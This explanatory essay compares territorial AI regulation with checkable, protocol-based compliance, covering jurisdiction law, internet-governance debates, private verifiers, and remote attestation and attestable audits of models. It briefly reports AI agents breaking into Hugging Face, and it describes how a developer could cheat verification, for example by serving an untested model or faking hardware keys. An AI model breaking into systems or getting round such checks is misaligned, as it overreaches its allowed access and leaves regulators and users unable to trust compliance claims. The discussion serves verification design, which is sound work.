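# Verifiable, protocol-based compliance as an alternative to territorial regulation of AI

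## What would it mean to govern AI by checkable standards instead of by territory?

Under protocol-based compliance, an actor shows that it meets a rule by providing evidence in an agreed technical form that others can check from anywhere. Territorial regulation instead binds an actor because of its link to a place, such as being based there, selling its model there or affecting people who live there. Nearly all binding AI law is territorial, which fits poorly with a product that is essentially a very large file. A company can train a model in one country, run it on machines in a second and sell access in a third. A regulator may then have no right to enter the building where it could learn what it most needs to know about the model.

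Suppose a developer in country A runs its model in a data centre in country B, and people in country C use the model over the internet. C's law allows this only if the model has passed an agreed safety test, such as one that measures how much the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer reports that the model passed. C's regulator wants proof of this, and proof that the model now used in C is the one that was tested.

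### What each country can do

International lawyers call a state's lawful power over conduct its jurisdiction, and they divide it into three powers: making rules (jurisdiction to prescribe), applying them to particular people through courts or tribunals (to adjudicate), and compelling people to comply (to enforce). *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes these definitions from an American digest of the law and explains that the powers are kept separate because different rules govern each one. A state can be entitled to make a rule but have no lawful way to force a particular company to obey it.

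The classic statement of the difference is the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1927 judgment in the Lotus case. In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish collier on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch after the Lotus reached Constantinople, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction over him, but the Permanent Court ruled for Turkey. Its judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, sets out two propositions that still frame the subject. The first is that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The second is that a state has wide discretion to apply its own laws, in its own courts, to things that happened abroad. In practice, Turkey could arrest the officer because he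 had sailed into a Turkish port, whereas the developer in A may never enter C.

Oxman (2007) explains in *Jurisdiction of States* that territory and nationality remain the basic grounds for making rules, but states have stretched the territorial ground a long way. Under the effects doctrine, a state may apply its law to an act committed elsewhere if the act causes injury at home. The Lotus case concerned the physical effects of a collision. Most disputes since then have concerned economic effects, because economic activity in one state can have effects in many. Oxman adds that the same is true of speech and the spread of information. A chatbot's answers look much more like speech than like the physical events in Lotus.

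The law is unsettled on how thin the link may be. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, the 1987 edition of the American digest, requires a "substantial effect" within the territory, actual or intended. The 2018 edition requires a "genuine connection", and Ryngaert regrets that it does not define the phrase further. It is unclear, for example, whether a dollar payment that merely clears through an American bank account connects a foreign deal to the United States, or whether a single customer in C connects a developer to C. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) describes the use of jurisdiction over persons and acts abroad as increasingly common, and links this to travel across borders and the growth of multinational companies.

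### The European Union's version: access to the market

The most developed example for AI is the scope rule in *Article 2* of the EU's AI Act. It covers providers (those who develop an AI system or model, or have one developed, and market it under their own name) who place it on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers deployers (those who use a system under their own authority) located in the EU, and providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". If C were the EU, the developer in A would fall under the Act by selling access there, regardless of the data centre's location in B.

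The output rule is meant to stop firms from escaping the Act by outsourcing. Recital 22 (Council of the European Union, 2024) describes a European firm that hires an operator outside the EU to carry out a task with a high-risk AI system. The operator uses the system to process data sent from the EU and returns the results, although nobody has marketed or used the system in the EU.

Recital 22 of the AI Act refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the binding rule in Article 2 requires only that the output be used there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024), an article in a data protection journal, calls the difference material. A developer who never meant to serve Europe could fall under the Act because a customer passed the output on. The journal article also finds the Act much broader than the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which reaches companies outside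 the Union if they offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the scope rule in the first paragraph of Article 2.

Shemtov (2026), in *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, argues that the Act's attempt to use market access to project copyright standards abroad rests on uncertain legal foundations and may fail to achieve its aims. The criticism is strongest for training, which ends before the model reaches any market. A duty to test a model that people in the Union are using is more closely tied to the Union's territory. The Act also deliberately excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so it offers little to states that worry about each other's armed forces.

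### Where the reach gives out

The power to enforce rules across borders has not grown in the same way as the power to make them. The standard example is Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that Italy's data protection authority fined 20 million euros in 2022 and ordered to delete Italians' data. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025) found that three years later the fine was unpaid and the data was still on the company's servers. An Italian commissioner was working with the US Federal Trade Commission merely to notify Clearview officially. The investigative outlet Solomon (2025) explains that Clearview appears to have no offices, assets or legal representatives in the European Union, and that European authorities cannot seize assets or compel payment in the United States.

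It can take years just to settle whether a law applies. In October 2025, a British court ruled that Clearview's service falls under the UK's data protection law, TRT World reported. A year later, the company was still contesting its fine, arguing that its technology does not monitor behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

A similar stand-off has already occurred over a chatbot. On 30 January 2025 Italy's authority, the Garante (2025), ordered the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told it that they do not operate in Italy and that European law does not apply to them. The business daily Il Sole 24 Ore later judged the word "blocks" in the Garante's announcement optimistic.

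Applied to the developer with its model in B, the general rules give roughly this division:

| Country | Make rules | Judge | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, home of the developer | Yes, over a company of its own | Yes, but its courts will rarely apply C's regulatory law | Against the company's assets and managers in A |
| B, home of the data centre | Yes, over what happens on its soil | Yes, with the same reservation | Against the machines: entry, seizure, shutdown |
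| C, home of the users | Yes, through effects or market access | Yes, though the developer may stay away | Against whatever is in C: customers, payments, network access |

C therefore lacks both enforcement power and information. It cannot seize the company's assets in A. It also cannot send an inspector to B, since, as Oxman notes, a state may not perform a governmental act on another's territory without that state's consent. B might refuse, and some states have gone further by passing blocking statutes, which forbid their nationals to cooperate in the enforcement of foreign laws. Checkable standards first help with the lack of information, because evidence can be sent to C even when C cannot send an inspector to B.

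### The four parts of protocol-based compliance

A working scheme needs a rule in checkable form, evidence, a checker, and a consequence if the check fails.

Many legal rules are not checkable. Colorado's original AI Act, which the state's legislature voted in May 2026 to replace, placed a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination on those who build and use high-risk systems, and no computation can settle whether someone took enough care. A numerical threshold is easier to check. Bowen and Lölfing report in *Patchwork vs Framework*, a 2026 comparison of American and European rules, that the EU's extra duties for the most powerful models begin at 10²⁵ operations of training computation, and that California's law on frontier models begins at 10²⁶. An outsider could in principle verify whether a model meets either threshold. But checkable rules can still differ between jurisdictions, and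 a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would meet the EU's threshold but not California's.

A checkable standard is not necessarily a good one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether a model scores below some level on a risk test from whether scoring below that level makes anyone safer. Verification answers the first question, but the second needs its own analysis, because even a flawless proof that a model passed a poor test gives little assurance of safety.

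Evidence is whatever the developer provides to show that it met the rule, such as a signed test report, a log, or a record generated by the hardware in B of what it is running. Baker and colleagues note that much of the checking is the same for every rule, because the checker must always establish which models, data and code the developer used before tests of them can be meaningful. They also distinguish declared from undeclared uses of computing power. A report on a declared model does not show whether an untested model is running in the next data hall.

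The checker may be C's regulator, a laboratory the regulator trusts, a rival government, or software on a customer's computer. A well-designed check gives the same result whoever runs it, which makes it possible to think of compliance as independent of place.

The consequence of failing to prove compliance is the part that technical proposals most easily leave out. C could refuse access to its market until it receives valid proof. The regulator would then no longer have to show a breach in a data centre it cannot enter, because a developer that offered no proof would be kept out of the market. Baker and colleagues describe a comparable presumption in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation. This approach suits some legal systems better than others. Bowen and Lölfing characterise the EU's tiers as conditions for market access and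 the American ones as triggers for enforcement after the fact, and a regime of the American sort has no point before market entry at which to demand proof. Engineers could also design chips to stop working when a check fails. Baker and colleagues urge caution with tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action.

### Hashes, signatures, provers and verifiers

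These schemes rely heavily on two old tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file, made by a public formula that turns a file of any size into a string of perhaps 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, the smallest change to the file gives a different one, and with a sound formula nobody can in practice construct a second file that matches. The regulator in C can therefore hold a model's hash without holding the model, which matters a great deal to a developer whose model is its most valuable secret.

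A digital signature shows which key holder approved a message and that nobody has altered the message since. The signer uses a private key to sign, and anyone can check the signature with the linked public key. The signature shows who vouched for the message, not whether the message is true, and it does so only if the signer has kept the private key safe and the checker knows whose public key it is.

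The prover is the party that must show compliance, here the developer, and the verifier is the party that checks it, here C's regulator. The prover wants to pass and to reveal as little as possible, so a protocol is useful only if it still works when the prover tries to cheat.

Suppose a testing laboratory in A runs the agreed test on the developer's model. It computes the model's hash and signs a short report giving the hash, the test version, the result and the date. The developer sends the report to C, where the regulator checks the signature against the laboratory's public key. The regulator can do this remotely, and it confirms that the laboratory reported a pass for the file with that hash. The regulator still doesn't know whether the machines in B are running that file, or whether the laboratory is competent and honest. Hardware can help establish which file the machines are running.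 Competence and honesty are harder to verify by protocol, so institutions are still needed to check them.

### Three versions of the idea

Governing AI by protocol can mean quite different things, depending mainly on who writes the rules and who imposes the consequences.

In the most ambitious version, protocols replace territorial authority. A developer would have to take the test because it had joined a network, much as a bank that joins a payment system accepts its rules, and the network would impose the consequence. Customers' software would not connect to a model without a valid proof, and cloud companies would not host it, whether or not any of them was in C. Internet lawyers argued over a similar proposal in the 1990s. The weakness of this version is that a developer may choose not to join, and customers may be happy to deal with that developer anyway.

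The recognition version keeps states in charge but has them accept each other's checks. C would accept a test carried out in A or B as if its own laboratory had done it, as mutual recognition agreements already provide for some ordinary products. Oxman lists agreement on the substance of the rules among the remedies for overlapping jurisdiction, and tax law offers an encouraging precedent because states have signed many treaties to avoid taxing the same income twice. States are further from agreement on AI. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* traces how far apart the EU, the United States and China remain in their approaches, and Bowen and Lölfing warn transatlantic companies that even a system's classification under one regime does "not travel" to another. Recognition also requires C to trust A's institutions, unless the evidence is strong enough for C to check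 the result itself.

In the most modest version, protocols only supply evidence under territorial law. C writes the rule, C's regulator and courts decide whether the developer met it, and C shuts the developer out if it did not. The signed report replaces a paper file or an inspector's visit. The EU's regime for high-risk systems could accept such evidence without changing its basic approach. From December 2027 at the earliest, providers will have to complete a conformity assessment before entering the market, while European authorities keep the power to order recalls and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The developer in A could produce a perfect proof and still lose access to C the following year if C's legislature decided the test was too easy.

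## Why replace territory, and what did the same debate about the internet show?

Legal duties accumulate for anyone who sells AI across borders. When Connecticut's legislature passed a wide-ranging AI law on 1 May 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the state would join California, Colorado and others that have AI laws despite a presidential order meant to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state rules. A developer who sells in all of these states must read every statute and may have to run several versions of much the same test. This duplication costs money, but a rich firm can often cope by meeting the strictest rule. Conflicting rules are worse because even a rich firm could not obey them all, for example if one state required developers to keep users' conversations for inspectors and another required them to delete the same conversations.

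Training makes the overlap harder to manage. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) that an AI lab cannot train a separate model for each state, because training is one process that runs for months. If one state's rules change that process, they change it for everyone, including people who cannot vote in that state.

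One argument for replacing territorial rules with shared protocols is that territorial rules impose duplicated and conflicting duties. Another is that they allow regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to wherever the rules are lightest. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), compares this to merchants docking a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. A developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome may move its work elsewhere and gain a competitive advantage by avoiding them. Marwala proposes that developers keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained and tested a model, which many countries would accept as a condition of entry to their markets.

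The remaining premise is that the activity has no single location. A question from a user in C also involves A and B. If a law must assign the activity to one place, any choice leaves out a government with a real interest. Together, the premises suggest attaching the rule to the model itself, so that one proof of compliance would count wherever people used it.

### Johnson and Post's four reasons for borders

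Lawyers made nearly the same argument about the internet thirty years ago. Johnson and Post began their 1996 article *Law And Borders* by asking why borders had mattered to law in the first place. They gave four reasons and illustrated them with trademarks:

- **Power.** A government can punish only the people and property it controls. The United States does not impose its trademark law on a Brazilian business in Brazil, partly because it would need physical control over people there.
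- **Effects.** Conduct mostly affects those nearby. A sign over Jones' Restaurant in Rio de Janeiro does no harm to a Jones' Restaurant in Oslo, since the two have no customers in common.
- **Legitimacy.** People who live under a law should have a part in making it, and those people mostly live inside the border.
- **Notice.** A border warns travellers that the rules are about to change.

Johnson and Post thought the internet destroyed all four. A website in Brazil affected Brazilians no more than one in Belgium, since they could open both just as easily. Users often didn't know where a server was. Customs officers could not inspect the traffic, and a determined user could reconfigure a connection to appear to be somewhere else. No local population had a better claim than any other to write the rules.

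Johnson and Post also argued that the effects doctrine would subject every website to every country's law at once. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed the right to regulate gambling on a foreign web page because a Minnesota resident could open it. By the same reasoning, they replied, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies.

Johnson and Post proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, bordered by screens and passwords. The system operators who ran online services would write the rules and enforce them by banishing offenders. A user on CompuServe would then know to follow CompuServe's terms of service, and would not have to guess whether the laws of Germany or Tennessee also applied. Johnson and Post's historical model was the law merchant, the rules that medieval traders developed because local lords' courts dealt mainly with land. The network version of protocol-based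 compliance also relies on banishment, since customers' software refuses to connect to an unproven model.

They claimed self-government only for online activities "that minimally impact the vital interests of sovereigns". A model that might help a novice make a biological weapon clearly falls outside that limit.

Reidenberg (1997), in *Lex Informatica*, focused more on the rules already built into the network than on who should govern it. Engineers make rules for everyone when they choose a network design, a standard or a default setting. A browser that rejects tracking files by default sets a privacy policy for everyone who never changes the settings. Reidenberg called this body of technical rules Lex Informatica and urged policymakers to recognise and encourage it. According to Katyal (2022), the theory was the basis for Lawrence Lessig's better-known book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*.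 Reidenberg's theory also suits checkable AI standards better than Johnson and Post's does, because it doesn't require states to withdraw and legislatures can use technical rules as readily as communities of users can.

### Goldsmith's reply

Goldsmith, in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), answered that people who use the internet are still in real places, as are the people they deal with and sometimes harm. Several countries' laws could also apply to one transaction before the internet. The US Supreme Court had recently applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers because their conduct, though legal in England, had substantial effects in the United States.

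Goldsmith answered the fear that every country's laws would apply at once by arguing that what counts is how far a state can enforce its laws. Tobago could pass a statute binding the whole world, but it could enforce it only against people who had a presence or assets in Tobago, whose own courts would carry out a Tobagan judgment, or whom it could extradite. Almost nobody who put up a web page in 1998 had reason to fear the laws of a distant country.

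That answer seems to concede the opposite problem, that a foreign source can ignore the law. Goldsmith's solution was indirect regulation. A state that cannot reach the source can punish local users, require local internet providers to screen traffic, and regulate the hardware and software through which the material arrives. Some people will evade these measures, just as some fifteen-year-olds get into bars with fake identity cards. A rule can work without stopping every case if it makes the conduct difficult or risky enough.

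Goldsmith's distinction between default and mandatory laws is the part of his reply most relevant to AI. A default law, like many rules of contract, applies unless the parties agree on something else. A mandatory law applies whatever they agree, usually to protect outsiders or to protect people from their own choices. Goldsmith was happy to let online communities decide matters covered by default laws, but the members of a network cannot consent on behalf of a stranger whom one of them defames. Likewise, they cannot consent on behalf of the victims of a misused AI model, who never accepted any terms of service. A required safety test is mandatory law in this sense, and developers and customers have no right to waive it by agreement among themselves.

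### The Yahoo case

A French court soon had to decide whether a state could apply its law to a foreign website. In May 2000 it ordered Yahoo to block access to auctions of Nazi objects on its American site, because displaying such objects is an offence in France. Yahoo objected that its servers were in the United States, that the American constitution's free speech protection would prevent enforcement there, and that no technology could do what the court asked.

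The judge appointed three experts to examine the last point, and the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces their findings. Internet access providers give each computer a numerical address from blocks allocated to them, so a website can often trace a visitor's address to a provider in a particular country. The French providers' association, whose members served 87% of people who connected from home, reported that about 21% of connections came through addresses that nobody could identify as French. From these figures the experts estimated that Yahoo could correctly place about 70% of French users. It would misplace AOL's French customers, for example, because they appeared to be in Virginia. Two of the experts added that Yahoo could ask visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, which would bring the success rate close to 90%.

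The third expert, Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's principal designers, disagreed about the declarations. He wrote that users could lie, and that it was hard to see why people worldwide should answer a question because of a French court order. But the judge had noticed that Yahoo's auction site already showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France. The company could also see where buyers wanted purchases delivered. On 20 November 2000 the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

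Geolocation, which infers a user's location, undermined much of Johnson and Post's argument. A website operator who can tell where visitors are has notice of whose law may apply, and can confine the site's effects by treating visitors differently by location. The court also accepted filtering that was 70% or 90% effective, much as Goldsmith had predicted.

The French order carried a penalty, but in 2001 a federal district court declared the order unenforceable in the United States, according to Samson's summary of *Yahoo, Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme, et al*. The Ninth Circuit overturned that ruling in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006). Eight of the eleven appeal judges found that the American court had jurisdiction over the French groups behind the case, but three of those eight considered the dispute not yet concrete enough to decide. Their votes,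 combined with those of the judges who denied jurisdiction, defeated Yahoo's suit, as Opinio Juris' *Ninth Circuit En Banc Dismisses Yahoo! Case* (2006) explains.

By then Yahoo had changed its own policy on such sales. EDRi (2006), a European digital rights group, reports that the majority was unsure how much was still in dispute and thought it "extremely unlikely" that any penalty could fall on Yahoo's American operations. So the French order may have influenced a company that France could not force to pay. But Yahoo had a French subsidiary and French advertisers, so its case is weak evidence about firms with no presence in the country.

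### What people propose now

Digital Watch (2026) calls the idea that cyberspace is a separate world a myth that still shapes AI governance. Most current AI proposals leave states in place and try to shift compliance checking, or part of the rule-making, to someone else.

*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) responds to a call from more than 30 mostly European countries for mandatory testing of frontier models and, possibly, a new international institution. Komaitis supports the testing but doubts the need for the institution. No single body runs the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate the numerical addresses, and ICANN coordinates names and other identifiers. Security developed in a similar way. After a self-spreading program, the Morris worm, disrupted large parts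 of the internet in 1988, separate response teams formed in many countries and sectors, and from 1990 a common forum helped them share what they learned.

Komaitis wants the same for AI, with evaluators in many countries working under common standards and accreditation, exchanging sensitive findings securely, and getting controlled access to models. A test in London should be comparable with one in Nairobi. Governments would still set the rules.

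Access is the difficult part of verification, because an AI evaluator needs the developer's permission, whereas a network operator in 1990 could examine its own machines. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports Frazier's account of what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote the outside report unpaid, without all the relevant files, and with $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied.

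Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, go further and propose that private firms do much of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield teaches at Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark works at the AI company Anthropic; they first published the idea in December 2019. They argue that legislatures lack the technical skill to turn their aims into detailed requirements, and that industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to make choices about values.

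Under their scheme, a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve the outcome, and keeps auditing them. Companies must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking. A private regulator could hold licences in many countries at once, so the developer in A might deal with a single firm that A, B and C had all approved. Governments could also recognise tests a private regulator carried out elsewhere. That would remove much duplicated work without requiring the three countries to agree on everything, though each licence would still come from a territorial government.

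American legislators have started to take up the model. Connecticut's new law includes the first pilot, according to Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such laws. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) reports that the state may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. A California bill that offered developers a shield from liability failed.

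The AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, who would then have a reason to be lenient. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk also stands to lose money. The objection also weakens the argument from arbitrage, because a company could look for a lenient verifier instead of a lenient country, and changing verifiers is much easier than moving a laboratory. The scheme uses government audits of the verifiers to guard against this, so its reliability depends on the same public capacity whose shortage inspired it. Hadfield and Freedman themselves accept, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* (2026), that some tasks belong to government alone.

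Frazier's case for private governance rests on American constitutional law. He argues that no state may impose its laws on another, so companies may be better places to experiment with AI policy, perhaps in sandboxes where they share information in return for flexible rules on their products. That constitutional limit does not bind other countries, such as France or India. Frazier also concedes that private governance tends to succeed only in competitive markets. Frontier developers do compete, but very few firms can afford to join them, and customers cannot easily tell which developer has done more to prevent a rare catastrophe.

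Some Internet-Drafts, which are working papers that anyone may submit to the IETF, take a more technical approach. *When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?* (Das, 2026) proposes a way to achieve what governments call digital sovereignty without data localisation, the requirement that data stay in the country. The draft is one inventor's proposal and is due to expire in March 2027. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

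Das separates the place where a computer processes data from the authority to let the result take effect. Machines in B could work on data from C and prepare an action, such as sending a dataset to a third party. A gateway at the exit would release the data only after checking for a valid authorisation, issued under C's policy, for that particular action and destination. The draft does not settle whose law should prevail when two countries claim authority, and Das notes that cryptography alone cannot prove where a machine is. The scheme also fails if data can leave by a route that avoids the gateway, and people in B are best placed to create such a route.

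### Which premises hold for AI?

The claim that the activity has no location is much weaker for AI than it was for the early web. Anyone could put up a web page from a bedroom, but advanced models run in large data centres that need power and scarce chips. Commercial developers can often tell roughly where customers are from their accounts, payments and network addresses. Komaitis acknowledges that AI's architecture is far more concentrated than the internet's. Frazier told the Broadband Breakfast panel that capital, computing power and talent sit in two countries, the United States and China.

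Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the model file for others to download and run. Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School told the same panel that no one knows how to deal with them once they have spread. These models come closest to Johnson and Post's picture of something everywhere at once. Protocols don't obviously handle them better than territorial law does, since a person running a private copy at home has no reason to show anyone a proof of compliance.

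Concentration restores the power of territorial governments, but very unevenly. The United States and China can inspect or shut down what happens on their soil, while most other countries are in C's position. These countries can still use Goldsmith's indirect regulation to a limited extent, for example by ordering local companies to stop buying a model. The internet debate showed that a country can often regulate at home without shared protocols, so the better argument for them is that C needs evidence from B.

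Regulatory arbitrage, in which a developer moves to a country with looser rules, is a greater risk for some rules than for others. A developer that moves its laboratory must still pass any test that a stricter country requires before it can sell to customers there. Rules about training, or about models that a company uses only internally, are easier to escape by moving.

The premise about duplicated duties has grown stronger. In 1998, Goldsmith could argue that foreign laws were mostly unenforceable against ordinary web users with no presence abroad. A leading AI developer sells in dozens of countries and has offices or partners in many of them, so many governments can enforce their laws against it.

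Sometimes companies solve this problem themselves by applying one market's rule everywhere, which lawyers call the Brussels effect when the rule comes from the EU. In December 1995, Bavaria's justice ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. Goldsmith recounts that CompuServe could not block the groups only in Germany, so it blocked them for customers worldwide. More recently, Broadband Breakfast reports, Anthropic adopted the EU's watermarking standard for identifying AI-generated content for all its users. People outside the EU thus benefit from a European rule without a treaty or any replacement of territorial law.

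Companies do not always apply a local rule worldwide. CompuServe soon began looking for a filter that would affect only Germany. Companies tend to apply a rule worldwide when separating markets costs more than complying everywhere, which is often true of training but much less often of restricting who may use a finished model. The market must also be too valuable to leave, and C's may be too small for that. Even when companies do apply the rule worldwide, Johnson and Post's complaint about legitimacy still applies, since users in Kenya or Brazil had no say in the European standard.

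Internet protocols also spread for a reason that doesn't apply to AI safety standards. A computer that doesn't follow these protocols can't exchange messages with the others, so its owner has an immediate motive to comply. But an AI model that hasn't been safety-tested answers questions just as well as one that has passed. The closest online parallel to an AI safety standard is the web certificate, because browsers warn users away from sites without a valid one. Nearly all web users go through a browser, but AI has no equivalent, so cloud companies, large customers or governments would have to agree to reject models without proof of compliance.

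## What can attestation and cryptographic proofs establish about an AI system?

A cloud company or a regulator can reject unproven models only if developers have a practical way to supply proof. In the running example, the laboratory's signed report covers a file with a particular hash, but C's regulator still has to find out whether the machines in B are running that file. One of the two main ways to show this is attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about what it is running. The other is a mathematical proof that a particular answer came from a particular set of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up most of a model file. In principle, both let the developer keep the weights secret.

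### Remote attestation step by step

The IETF's general description of the hardware method comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The lead authors worked at Microsoft, Intel, Huawei and two smaller organisations, so both American and Chinese manufacturers had a part in the vocabulary. The hardware is often a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator. If the data centre in B had such processors, the check would go roughly as follows:

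1. The manufacturer builds a private key into each processor, where nobody can read it out, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. C's regulator keeps the manufacturer's own public key on file.
2. When the machine starts, each layer of software takes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. Code in read-only memory hashes the program that loads the operating system, which hashes the core of the operating system, and so on up to the program that runs the model. That program hashes the weights.
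3. The regulator sends the machine a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The processor signs a reply that contains the hashes and the nonce. A recording of last month's reply would contain a different number, so the regulator knows that this one is new.
5. The regulator checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the hashes with reference values. For the software these come from whoever published it, and for the weights from the laboratory's report.
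6. The result goes to whoever must act on it, which Birkholz and colleagues call the relying party. This could be a cloud company that admits only proven models, or the regulator itself.

The hardware measures the weights only indirectly, through the program that loads them. A program could be written to hash the tested file and run a different one. C's regulator therefore has to read the program's source code, or rely on someone who has read it, and accept only the hash of a version that runs the same file it hashes.

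A correct reply also describes the machine's state only at the moment of signing. That state could change just afterward, and Birkholz and colleagues accept that more frequent checks can shorten the time between checks but not eliminate it. A trustworthy timestamp would be simpler than a nonce, but many trusted execution environments have no reliable clock of their own.

The developer could also keep one compliant server for the regulator and send customers to another. To prevent this, the protected environment can create an encryption key and include the public half in its signed reply. A customer's software then encrypts each question with that key, so only the attested environment can read it. The customer's software therefore has to take part in the check, much as a browser checks a website's certificate.

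Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two ways of passing on the evidence. In the passport model, a checker in A examines the evidence once and signs a result, which the developer can show in many countries. In the background-check model, the developer sends the raw evidence to C, which forwards it to a checker it chooses. The passport model is convenient among countries that trust each other's checkers, and only the results need a common format. With background checks, C doesn't have to trust a checker in A. But raw evidence can include details that would help an attacker, such as the version of a machine's internal software, so a developer may hesitate to send it to a rival state.

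### Running the safety test inside the hardware

Relying on the laboratory's report still means trusting the laboratory. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses the same hardware to remove much of the need for that trust by running the test inside a trusted execution environment. The design is for a developer and an auditor who distrust each other. The developer will not share the model's weights, and the auditor will not share the test questions because the developer might train the model on them.

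The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test's code and questions. The developer and the auditor each check the environment's attestation, then send their encrypted material to the environment. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement linking this result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

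When customers later use the model, a fresh environment loads it and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the question, the answer, the model and its test score. A customer who receives a dangerous answer could take that statement to the regulator as evidence that the test missed something. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could similarly show a court after an accident that the car was running the audited software.

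They built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. For comparison, they ran the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models.

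The protected version produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Most of the difference arose because Nitro Enclaves run on general-purpose processors, which are slow at this work. The same kind of processor without protection cost $2.61, so the protection roughly doubled the price. (The paper's own factor of 21.7 compares the unprotected processor with the GPU.) Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

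The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Compression and a shorter context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) explain most of this gap. The gap matters because the design lets a developer test a compressed copy and serve the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from the full model. That statement proves how the copy was made, but not that the two models behave alike. A regulator worried about biological weapons would do better to require tests of the exact file that customers will use.

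Protected hardware is already a fairly ordinary commercial product. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites an industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% reported using it in production and 57% were testing it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, extends the protection to the GPU's own memory. Large models are harder to protect because they run on many GPUs at once. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protection did not yet span several GPUs, and Forough and colleagues still list the performance of protected GPUs on large language models as an open problem.

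### Who vouches for the hardware?

The whole attestation depends on the key the manufacturer built into the processor. Birkholz and colleagues use the term root of trust for components that produce no evidence about themselves, so somebody has to vouch for them. For AI chips, the manufacturer nearly always does this. If the manufacturer certified a key that someone kept outside any chip, an ordinary computer could sign any hashes its owner chose, and C's regulator would see nothing wrong with the message. The manufacturer is also subject to the laws of its own country, whose government might pressure it.

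Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification that relies on features built into chips. They propose publishing the designs for the security parts of a chip, and methods for scanning finished chips to check whether they match the published designs. Much of this still needs research, and states might have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure.

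Another weakness is that the party C is trying to check has possession of the machines in B, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a checker may want to trust only devices on premises it considers secure, but C has no such premises in B.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that because no chip can resist every attack, the right standard is hardware that shows when it has been tampered with, comparable to what international nuclear inspectors rely on. Someone must then be allowed to inspect the hardware. Ansari also treats companies, non-state groups and governments as separate classes of adversary, which seems the right way to judge attestation. A company that tampered with its processors would risk losing its customers and reputation, while a government in B that wanted to mislead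 C would have more resources and less to fear.

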